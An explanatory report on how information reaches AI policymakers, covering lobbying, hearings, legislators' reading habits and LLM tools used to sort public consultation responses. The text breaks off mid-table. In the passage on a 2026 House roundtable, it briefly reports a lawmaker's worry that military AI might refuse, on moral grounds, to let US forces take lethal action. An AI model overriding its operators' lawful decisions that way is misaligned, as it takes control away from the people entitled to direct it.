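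Hall and Deardorff's theory fits less well when legislators are undecided. It predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach them, since the help might be wasted. But Jacobson and colleagues found that early AI policy lacked settled coalitions and clear party positions. An aide whose boss merely "wants to do something on AI" is not yet anyone's ally, and the first convincing briefing may help shape the boss's position.

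### When an interested adviser is worth hearing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a somewhat different decision. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel found that the adviser will reveal only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a new model's danger is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the number. The regulator wants the strictness of the safeguards to match the danger, while the company wants them 10 points looser. For each, the harm from a decision grows with the square of its distance from the level they want.

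If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would subtract 10 from every one, so exact figures are not credible. A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the company says "high" when the danger is above 70 and "low" otherwise, and the regulator responds with the middle of the range, 85 for "high" and 35 for "low". A company whose model is at 70 would like safeguards of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it gains nothing by lying. It has no reason to lie at other levels of danger either, because it prefers 85 when the danger is above 70 and 35 when it is below.

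The company's message is therefore informative even though the regulator knows it is biased. It is more informative when it goes against the company's interest, because "high" narrows the danger to a range of 30 points and "low" only to a range of 70. The messages become less informative as the two sides' aims diverge. With a gap of 20 points, the company will say "high" only when the danger is above 90, and with a gap of 25 or more, its messages carry no information. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, shows that an adviser who shares the listener's aims can reveal everything, while one whose aims are directly opposed can reveal nothing.

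The regulator could also consult a campaign group that knows the danger but wants safeguards 10 points stricter than the regulator does. In one stable pattern, the group says "low" only when the danger is below 20, and the company says "high" only when it is above 80. When they disagree, the regulator knows that the danger is between 20 and 80 and chooses 50. Each adviser concedes less often than it would alone, but the regulator still learns more from the pair. A second company with the same interests as the first could just repeat the first company's message.

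Information helps a regulator most when it can be checked. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts unverifiable talk with disclosures in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose the company holds a test result that anyone could verify, and the regulator knows it does. If the regulator responded to silence with safeguards of 80, a company with a danger level of 60 would publish its result to get safeguards of 60 instead. In any group of silent companies, those with below-average danger gain by publishing. As they do, the average danger of the remaining silent companies rises, until the regulator can assume that a silent company has the worst possible result.

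| Who advises the regulator | Ranges the regulator can tell apart | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0–100 | 833 |
| The company | 0–70, 70–100 | 308 |
| The company and the campaign group | 0–20, 20–80, 80–100 | 193 |
| The company, with a result anyone can check | The exact figure | 0 |

Real regulators may not know whether a company ran a test, in which case its silence proves little. The example also assumes that everyone knows which outcome the adviser favors. Hall and Deardorff think this is usually clear from a group's past statements, and that lying can ruin a lobbyist. It can be less clear with AI. A developer that warns of danger may be speaking against its own interest, or it may expect the resulting rules to burden its smaller rivals more.

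### Who testifies

Hearings are the part of this supply that researchers can count. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 US congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. About 25% of the witnesses came from government agencies, 17% from business, including agriculture, 8% from think tanks and universities, and 2% from labour unions. Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s, so each invitation to testify matters more.

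The committee's chair fills most of those places, although the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. Ban and colleagues found that the choice depends on the chair's purpose. When a House committee explores a subject without a bill before it, larger shares of the witnesses are agency officials, researchers and corporations. Once there is a bill, larger shares come from unions, trade associations and membership groups, which can tell the committee who will support or oppose the measure. The share of agency witnesses also falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of researchers rises by two, when the president and the chair belong to different parties.

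After Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the two House committees that had relied on it most cut their share of research witnesses by at least 24%. Ban and colleagues suggest that the committees had needed the office's staff to find and sort experts for them. This explanation is plausible, but with only two committees it is hard to rule out other changes that affected both.

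Ban and colleagues also compared how analytical different witnesses' testimony was, using the share of words that appear on a list associated with analysis. Agency officials and researchers scored highest and private citizens near the bottom, but the gap was about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,923. Because the measure only counts words, a misleading statistic could score as well as a sound one.

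Leach describes the witnesses at the six Senate hearings on AI as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, although the numbers are less clear. Leach counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants but also reports that 21 people testified. The ten seem to include two professors, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach lists under both academia and industry.

Classifying witnesses by affiliation can also hide a one-sided panel. In September 2025 a House subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state AI laws. All three Republican witnesses said it should, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). They came from the University of Texas and two think tanks, the Stimson Center and the free-market R Street Institute, so Ban and colleagues' scheme would class them all as research witnesses. The R Street witness, Adam Thierer, had also testified before another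 House subcommittee that May. *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, a news report republished by R Street, lists him beside a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce and says a witness for the Democrats defended state laws.

### What AI lobbying costs

Companies' lobbying totals are readily available but easy to misread. For 2025, Transformer gives $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google, and $6 million for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives the same figure for Meta but $13.1 million for Google's parent, Alphabet. The table also includes spending from April to June 2026, as reported in Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*.

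| Company | 2025 ($ million) | April–June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | nearly 6 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 or 16.5 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | about 3 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | 6 | 3.2 |

These totals cover everything the companies lobby on. For the largest firms, that includes digital taxes, privacy, online safety and copyright, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The specialist AI developers spend far less, but their spending is growing quickly, and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta remained the largest spender in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

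Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Such estimates are rough because US lobbying filings give one sum per client and do not divide it by subject.

Counting lobbyists avoids that problem. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The count includes anyone whose filings mentioned one of these subjects even once, so it measures how widely the subject has spread better than how intensely anyone is lobbying. The Chamber of Commerce hired the most, with 91. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, hired 51, more than Amazon. Much of what officials hear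 about AI therefore comes from businesses that use it or sell products built on it.

### What only developers know

Outside groups rarely know as much about a danger as the company does, though the campaign group in the example above did. Only the developer knows how its unreleased models perform, which unpublished tests it ran, and what went wrong during training. Officials can try to get this information through disclosure rules, outside evaluators and the developer's staff.

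Much disclosure is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on whether they had reported what they promised. Google got full credit for disclosing its Gemini model's limitations based on a short section at the end of a technical report. The score shows only that a company addressed a topic, so an official who needs to know how bad the limitations are has to read further. Legally requiring companies to publish the results of a named test would be more useful, because omissions would then be visible.

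Outside evaluators can examine what a company will not publish, but they usually work on the company's terms, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's redactions. Employees can reveal problems that no outsider knew to ask about, but they risk their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and he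 replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing what an evaluator needs, and then it matters whether the rule was reasonable. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would settle this, so officials know less than the company about the dismissals, just as they do about the models. Whoever is right, if other staff come to believe that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less, and so will the governments that rely on them.

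### The charge of industry capture

Critics argue that the industry has captured AI policy, meaning officials have come to serve the companies they are supposed to govern. Leach argues that industry witnesses taught senators to see AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and tied to American values, which made strict regulation look futile or unpatriotic. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. By their count, corporate interests accounted for 82% of the pairings between AI lobbyists and clients in 2025.

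Companies can dominate the supply of information without controlling the result. Leach quotes both an Nvidia vice president and a senator saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but the senator said it first, two hearings earlier. The boldest figure Leach quotes, a value of at least $14 quadrillion for human-level AI, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor. Congress's failure to pass a major AI law does not show that lobbyists prevented one, because Congress neglects most subjects for years at a time. Companies also hire more lobbyists when they expect legislation, which could explain the rise in their numbers.

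Election spending is harder to describe as supplying knowledge. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterms. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory, lobbyists can only help their existing allies, but campaign money can also gain them new ones.

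The companies' best reply is that governments need their knowledge. A legislature that refused to hear from developers would be regulating models based on guesses by people who had never tested them. Lawmakers also don't simply accept what executives tell them. Carrier Management (2026) reports that at a House roundtable with AI firms, academics and business users in April 2026, one member worried about military AI refusing on moral grounds to let US forces take lethal action, and another worried about AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. The companies' reply justifies hearing from them, but not letting them choose which facts to present or hearing them without anyone present who can contradict them.

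Funded advocacy groups need the same scrutiny. Public Citizen and the Campaign Legal Center both campaign against corporate influence, and high counts help their campaigns. Their counts come largely from public filings that a critic could check, so they deserve more trust than the accompanying conclusions about cause. Groups that warn of catastrophe also have interests and donors. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Leach refers readers to Politico's reporting on the institute's $665 million in cryptocurrency.

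Academics may have ties to technology companies or to donors who want AI slowed down. When Representative Ro Khanna invited 22 academics to a roundtable to hear voices other than the companies', Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that 15 had links to large technology firms. It defined links broadly, counting past employment and consulting but also membership of an organisation that had received the firms' money. The same standard would also flag researchers at institutes whose donors want AI slowed down, and staff on privately funded fellowships in Congress. Such a tie is a reason to ask which way an adviser leans. Knowing this also helps officials notice when advisers say something that goes against their leaning, such as a safety group conceding that a model is less dangerous than it had feared.

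## How politicians and their staff select what to read

Suppose a university institute with no stake in AI rules emails a legislator a 20-page report on how developers test frontier AI for dangerous abilities. Before the report can affect a decision, somebody has to open the email, an aide has to decide the legislator should see it, and the legislator has to consider it worth acting on. Most documents fail at one of these steps, often for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

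### The inbox

Some of the clearest figures on whether legislators' offices open the research they are sent come from emails about child abuse and neglect, not AI. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 US state legislators a research summary with a link to a one-page policy brief and an offer of advice. Of these, 18.7% opened the first email, 3.2% clicked on the link and 0.3% asked for advice. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because some email systems block the tracking. The researchers also could not tell whether a legislator or an aide had clicked.

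Before opening an email, an office sees little more than the sender and the subject line. When the subject line mentioned the economic impact of child maltreatment, 22.8% of offices opened the email, compared with 18.5% and 14.9% for two versions that did not. But the researchers had assigned whole states to each version, and once they allowed for differences between states, chance could explain the gap. About 3% of offices clicked through to the brief, whichever version they received. Purtle and colleagues therefore advise senders to put their most important evidence in the email itself.

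Staff screen out messages that look irrelevant, but they are less good at screening out those written by AI. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment in which over 7,000 state legislators received emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Response rates differed by only 2%. Offices are probably more suspicious now, but language models also write much better than GPT-3 did.

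### Office procedures

For *Surviving Information Overload* (2016), Walgrave and Dejaeghere interviewed 14 Belgian ministers and party leaders in 2013 about how they cope with too much information. The politicians said they relied on office procedures, personal rules of thumb, and confidence that they could repair their mistakes.

Staff carry out most of the procedures. One minister makes them write every note to a fixed template, with standard sentences, so that he can read it faster. A party leader meets everyone who matters in the party every Monday and ends the day feeling that he knows what they are all doing. All the interviewees assign subjects to specialist aides, who keep track of the facts until the politician needs them. Some also ask a trusted confidant how important a piece of news is.

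Fitting the institute's 20-page report into a template of a few standard sentences would remove most of its detail and probably its caveats. An office that divides subjects among specialists can miss a whole document if it falls outside all of their subjects. For example, an office with aides for health, trade and defence may have no one whose job is to notice a report on AI testing.

Software may soon do some of this sorting. *AI Essentials for State Legislatures* (2025), a webinar from the National Conference of State Legislatures, reports that state legislatures have begun to use AI for advanced searches and for drafting reports from meeting minutes. If an office also used such a tool to summarise its incoming mail, Deutsch's objection to a single filter would apply, because nobody would see what the tool left out.

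### Rules of thumb

Politicians then apply their own rules to whatever their staff pass on. Walgrave and Dejaeghere identify four.

Politicians use ideology as one filter, ignoring information that has no bearing on their party's aims. Party leaders rely on it most, because journalists expect them to comment on everything, including, as one leader complained, "the sexual life of the ants". Ministers rely more on specialisation, ignoring subjects outside their portfolio. In a coalition, the agreement between the governing parties, which one minister called her "shopping list", further narrows what they read.

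Many also ask whether they could achieve anything, and set aside problems that look hopeless, even ones that may be serious. One minister told an important advisory commission not to come back the next month because he was not going to do what it wanted. The last rule is to wait, because some things stop mattering in the meantime. A party leader who almost never reads email on holiday estimated that 80% of it was irrelevant two weeks later.

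Politicians and their staff may pass over a report on AI testing for several reasons. Their party may have no position on the subject, and several ministers may each think it is another's responsibility. A minister in a small country may also doubt that national rules would change what a foreign developer does. Delay is more likely to harm a report about a particular model than one about a slow-moving problem, because the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the report.

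### Confidence that mistakes can be repaired

The interviewees knew that these filters sometimes remove the wrong things, but were not very worried. One party leader said of unread material, "I'll come to know later whether it was important or not". Power helps to justify this confidence, because a party leader can delay a decision more easily than a backbencher can. A second party leader described claiming not to understand a matter in order to postpone it, then reading up on it before the next meeting.

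This confidence works well when a neglected problem returns in time for someone to deal with it. A politician who misses a story about housing subsidies can usually go on television the next day and correct the impression. The same confidence is riskier with AI, where evidence of harm may arrive late and a release may be hard to undo. One of the party leaders warned that even in ordinary politics, something that seems insignificant can become "the rope they want to hang you with" within 48 hours.

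A sample of 14 is small, but it covers most of the roughly 20 people Walgrave and Dejaeghere wanted to study, including all seven leaders of the Dutch-speaking parties. Because the interviewees brought up these habits themselves, the interviews are good evidence that the habits exist. They are not good evidence of how common the habits are, since a politician who did not mention waiting may still do it. The interviews also cannot show which habits work. The interviewees believed that they were well informed, but they might have believed this whatever their habits. Belgian party leaders are also unusually powerful, so the mix of habits will differ elsewhere. The interviews add first-hand accounts of individuals neglecting most signals, which researchers using aggregate models of attention have to infer from budgets and laws.

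### An experiment with Danish candidates

In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg measured what politicians clicked on instead of asking them what they read. About a month before Denmark's local elections in November 2021, they emailed more than 6,000 candidates and offered each a short report on either climate change or public schools in their region. They randomly varied whether the email described the report as covering statistics, citizens' attitudes, the parties' opinions or the media's focus. Of the 6,035 candidates in the main analysis, 25.3% clicked within two weeks.

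| What the report highlighted | All candidates who clicked | Incumbents who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| Public opinion | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| Rival parties | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Media coverage | 23.2% | 18.9% |

The report on rival parties drew 2.5 percentage points fewer clicks than the one on statistics (95% confidence interval from 5.6 points fewer to 0.6 more), a difference that could be due to chance. The report on media coverage drew 3.7 points fewer than the one on statistics (from 6.7 to 0.6 fewer), so that difference is probably real, though it could be very small. Senninger and Seeberg had expected the report on rival parties to attract the most interest, since a rival's attention to a problem suggests that it will matter in the campaign.

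The kind of information made only a modest difference among candidates as a whole. The topic mattered about as much, with 27.2% clicking on reports about schools and 23.4% on those about climate change. Incumbents had a much stronger preference for statistics and were ten percentage points more likely to click on them than on media coverage. In 18 follow-up interviews, politicians said they often hear about a problem from citizens and then check the numbers to see whether it is real.

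Researchers at a university sent the emails, and recipients may particularly want statistics from a university. The candidates already got information from newspapers and debates with their rivals, so the experiment measured their appetite for more information about each subject. They had no staff to handle their email, so a minister's office could filter the same message quite differently. The lack of staff may also help explain why a quarter of the candidates clicked, compared with only 3.2% of the American legislators.

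### Familiar sources and public channels

Much of what politicians read comes from sources they already use. *Hierarchy position & personality predict politicians' choice of information sources* (Joly and Hofmans, 2022) reports a survey of 269 of the 413 politicians in Belgium's national and regional parliaments and governments. Each named up to three sources they used most often for the issues they cared about most. Personal contacts received the most mentions (164), followed by the politician's own party (118) and industry associations (112). Scientific institutions received 84 mentions, and politicians from other parties received none. A research institute's report may therefore be more likely to be read if it comes from someone the legislator knows.

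Ministers, party leaders and other senior politicians relied more on science than backbenchers did. Joly and Hofmans write that senior politicians were 3.49 times more likely to name scientific institutions, but this figure matches an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood. For example, if 28% of backbenchers named scientific institutions, an odds ratio of 3.49 would mean that about 58% of senior politicians did, roughly twice the share. The survey cannot show why they differed. Senior politicians may have better access to scientists, or they may want sources that opponents will find hard to attack.

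The channel through which research arrives also affects whether politicians expect to read it. In *How Mass Media Attract Political Elites' Attention*, Sevenans showed 410 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel three fictional research headlines, each described as coming from either a newspaper article or a report emailed to them personally. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their likelihood of reading further 0.59 points higher when the item was in the newspaper. A headline about diversity scored about two points lower than one about housing, so the subject had a larger effect than the channel. Sevenans measured only intentions, and people may overestimate how much they will read.

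This result is compatible with the Danish one. The Danish candidates were less interested in a report about what the media were writing, whereas Sevenans tested a research finding that a newspaper had published. Politicians may distrust how the media choose which problems to cover and still want to read what their voters are reading.

Which media carry a finding may also matter. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) summarises a study of more than 122 million tweets, which found that US state legislators' attention to issues follows that of politically engaged constituents and members of Congress. State-level media had a moderate influence, while national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial influence. Tweets show what legislators discuss in public, which may differ from what they read.

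Politicians read some documents because they asked for them. *Problem Solving and the Demand for Expert Information in Congress* examines private requests made between 1997 and 2017 to the Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for members of Congress. Members asked for more expert information on issues that had become prominent with the public. An office may therefore want a report that it ignored months earlier, if someone remembers that the report exists.

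### An experiment with emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran a similar experiment on AI. With a leading AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices received expert information about AI, with fact sheets. Others received a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. A control group received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of the three types of email emphasised either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects, which made six versions. Every email invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators that December.

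Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the linked material, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control group, and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories were as effective as expert information, even on a subject as technical as AI. The economic and ethical versions also did as well as each other.

Both increases are relative, so their practical importance depends on how many offices engaged overall. Senninger and Seeberg call their own click rate of 25.3% "on par" with Schiff and Schiff's, which suggests that about a quarter of the offices in Schiff and Schiff's study responded. Purtle and colleagues got clicks from only 3.2% of much the same population. The table shows what the increases would mean at each of these overall rates if the three groups were equal in size. Its figures are illustrations,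 not Schiff and Schiff's own counts.

| Assumed overall rate | Control | Expert information | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% |

Expert information would attract the attention of about six more offices in every hundred at the higher rate, but fewer than one more at the lower rate.

Part of the increase may also come from the control email, which offered little to read except the think tank's website, so almost anything substantial about AI might have attracted more clicks. The comparison between stories and expert information is more useful because both groups had something about AI to open.

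Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes a series of email trials about substance use. Legislators' offices clicked more often when senders told a story about themselves, but a story about someone else did not improve engagement and sometimes reduced it. Schiff and Schiff's stories were not about the sender either, so the effect of such stories may depend on the subject or on how new it is to the reader.

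Schiff and Schiff report that in their experiment, legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The legislatures that most need help are therefore hard to reach, since those with the least information of their own were also less likely to respond to an email offering some.

The experiment took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when messages about AI were still new to most state legislatures. Legislators now receive many more. In 2021, the economic and ethical versions appealed equally to legislators in each party, but that may have changed. Jacobson and colleagues describe early AI policymaking as seemingly bipartisan and examine how such issues become polarised.

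### What a click measures

A click shows that a message briefly got someone's attention, but not that they believed it, since an aide may open a fact sheet to look for weaknesses in it. Someone who clicks may also read no further. In the Danish experiment, fewer than one candidate in ten went on to download a report, whichever kind of information it highlighted.

A story and a fact sheet about facial recognition may attract equally many clicks but leave readers with very different understandings of the risk. Someone who reads about Robert Williams's arrest learns that facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest, but not how often this happens or whether newer systems make fewer errors. A fact sheet might answer those questions.

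Votes also depend on factors such as the party's position, constituents and what a committee allows onto the floor. Even small public actions can be hard to change. Purtle and colleagues searched legislators' newsletters and social media posts for two months after sending their first email. The economic version of the email had no overall effect on how often legislators mentioned child maltreatment or related terms.

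*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) reports experiments in which information from staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion changed the positions legislators took on policy proposals. Information can therefore affect legislators' positions as well as their attention. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures. Policy expertise from lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, but the same expertise did have an effect when a legislative staffer provided it. An aide who reads the institute's report and briefs the legislator may therefore have more influence than a lobbyist who delivers it in person.

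A legislator may not need to read a report to be influenced by it. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a study of legislators who joined new committees in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began to vote with them more often on the new committee's subjects, presumably because they now considered the new committee members better informed. One member of the relevant committee who reads a report could therefore influence several votes, for better or worse depending on how well that member understood it.

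## How governments process mass consultations

In an open consultation, a government publishes a proposal or a set of questions and invites anyone to respond. It is less free to ignore the responses than a legislator is to ignore an unsolicited report. When a US agency proposes a rule, the public's comments and the agency's answers become part of a formal record, and as Najera, Moon and colleagues explain in *When Models Disagree* (2026), the final rule must be supported by that record. UK departments run around 600 consultations a year, some of which receive more than 100,000 responses.

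### From the call to the decision

Suppose a government proposes a rule for any AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. An engineer points out in a comment that a developer could avoid the rule by training two smaller models and merging them. That comment could get lost at any of six stages.

A consultation can lose useful information at several stages, starting with the call for responses. If the call only asks whether a threshold should be higher or lower, an engineer has no obvious place to say that developers could evade it. The government also misses everyone who did not hear about the call or had no time to answer. Officials then remove duplicates, usually by reducing a campaign's identical letters to one entry and a count. If the engineer added the point to the end of a campaign's template, it may be discarded with the copies.

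Next, analysts sort the comments by theme, normally by reading a sample, listing its themes, and marking which ones each comment contains. The engineer's comment might end up under "concerns about the threshold", beside hundreds from people who say only that the threshold is too strict. From the summary, ministers learn which themes were common, but little about how good the arguments were. Finally, ministers weigh the summary against costs, party commitments and lobbying. Unless they publish their reasons, the engineer cannot tell whether they rejected the point or never saw it.

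### Three consultations on AI

In October 2025 Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public 26 questions about its next AI strategy. ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026) reports over 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants. If each response answered one question, the average participant answered about six of the 26, so different questions may have drawn different groups of people. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that more than a third of those who disclosed their industry worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity. The consultation lasted 30 days, and Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources.

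ISED used survey software and four language models to find common themes. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, lists the models as Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. ISED said human reviewers had checked and refined the results, but according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, ISED also took some of the summary's text directly from the models' output. The summary said that priorities varied widely. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* measured the division by counting keywords, and found that ethical harms mattered to respondents about as much as economic growth. Keyword counts are crude because they don't distinguish people who fear a danger from people who dismiss it.

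ISED said the responses would help guide the strategy, a claim too vague to check. It also received 32 reports from the 28 members of an expert task force. An official could read every report in full, so the task force had an advantage over the public whatever the quality of its advice. Critics wrote an open letter objecting to the number of industry members on the task force, and the letter led to a rival public consultation.

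The UK's consultation on copyright and AI ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and received 11,520 responses (Wilkins, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, 2026). The government wanted to let developers train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Only 3% of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations who used the online portal supported this option, while 88% wanted to require a licence in every case (Squire Patton Boggs, *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence*, 2026).

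Those percentages describe only the people who replied. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* says the government attributed them partly to the large number of creators who responded, and that respondents from the technology sector preferred the options creators disliked. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government nevertheless stopped calling the opt-out its preferred approach in March 2026, though it kept all the options open. The creative industries had also campaigned publicly against the proposal, so the consultation was probably only part of the reason.

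In early 2025, the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates research on information technology, published 10,068 responses after removing confidential and sensitive material. Respondents included large technology companies, investors, universities and campaign groups, according to *The People Have Spoken* by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka. Because the responses were public, the think tank IFP was able to use AI to extract the recommendations from all of them into a searchable database.

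IAPP's *AI in every home* compares the comments with the finished plan. It also notes that three executive orders issued alongside the plan bind federal agencies, whereas the plan does not. The comparison can show where the plan matches the comments, but not whether the comments influenced it, since the administration may have already held the same views.

### How Consult sorts responses

The UK government's main tool for this work is Consult, built by a government team called the Incubator for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's public record of the tool, *Consult*, describes a series of instructions to a language model, which in May 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model first adds background from the proposal to each consultation question. It then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing, lists the topics in batches of responses, merges duplicates, and rewrites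 the topics in neutral language. Officials can edit the list before the model assigns each response to one or more topics, or to none. Neutral wording avoids prejudging the issue, but a topic such as "freedom of choice" no longer shows which side a person took.

To evaluate the tool, the Incubator compares its themes with those of human reviewers, using a measure called F1. For a single response,

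F1 = 2 × themes in both lists ÷ (themes in the tool's list + themes in the reviewer's list)

If the tool assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average F1 over all responses. In the table, the results for a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures come from *Consult Evaluation* by Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025). Those for a review of the water industry come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, and those on disability benefits come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

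| Consultation | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first phase | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second phase | 0.86 | not measured |

The benefits evaluation was the largest, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions. In the second, one reviewer checked up to 5,000 per question. The Incubator concluded that Consult's themes matched the reviewers' themes more closely than the reviewers' themes matched each other.

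This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers saw Consult's answers and changed only those they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers each change 20% of the tool's answers, independently and never in the same way. Each agrees with the tool 80% of the time, but they agree with each other only 64%. The tool would then look more reliable than the reviewers even if all their changes were right. The campaign responses, which came through a third party's website, are another reason for caution. A jump from under 0.5 to 0.86 suggests the score depends heavily on how the review is set up.

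The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool in two ways. The tool's F1 score was 0.93 when reviewers started from its answers and 0.75 when people had sorted the responses without seeing its answers. The two tests used different consultations, so reviewers deferring to the tool may not explain the whole gap. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers and Consult labelled the same responses, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the two policy advisers.

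The announcement about the water review also says that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But the 83% figure gave Consult two chances to match. A tool that independently matched each group 60% of the time would match at least one 84% of the time. The review's F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and they still favour Consult, but by a smaller margin.

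The savings are large. Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to the water review in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is 1.6 seconds per response, too little time to read them all, although the team separately read responses from stakeholders in detail. The Department for Transport estimates that its own tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. Some of the work shifts to approving the list of themes, which Scottish officials found so demanding that Makinson and colleagues judged the process unsustainable for future consultations. The Incubator is still testing Consult on a few live consultations, and its page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives 2027 for a wider release.

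### Different models, different themes

The choice of model can change which themes officials see in public comments, even when every model passes the usual accuracy test. Najera and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. All four identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with at least 91% accuracy. When the models chose their own themes, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments. Giving them a list of 17 categories written by experts raised agreement to 30%, but their accuracy on themes then ranged from 41% to 70%.

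One convenience store worker wrote that having to keep a set number of each product on display would cause perishable food to spoil. One model labelled this "inventory waste", another "small store burden", and the other two "small business impact". All three labels are reasonable, but an official who reads about waste might relax the rule for perishable food, while one who reads about small businesses might exempt small shops. Better models may make fewer outright mistakes, but they cannot settle which of several reasonable labels is most useful.

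### The rare decisive comment

A high average score can also hide that a tool missed the most important comment. Suppose the consultation on the computing threshold receives 10,000 comments, each containing two themes, and only the engineer points out the loophole. Tool A sorts the other 9,999 perfectly but files the engineer's comment under "supports regulation" and misses the loophole, so its F1 for that comment is 2/3. Tool B finds the loophole but misses one theme in each of 2,000 other comments, so its average F1 is lower than Tool A's.

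| | Comments with an error | Average F1 | Finds the loophole |
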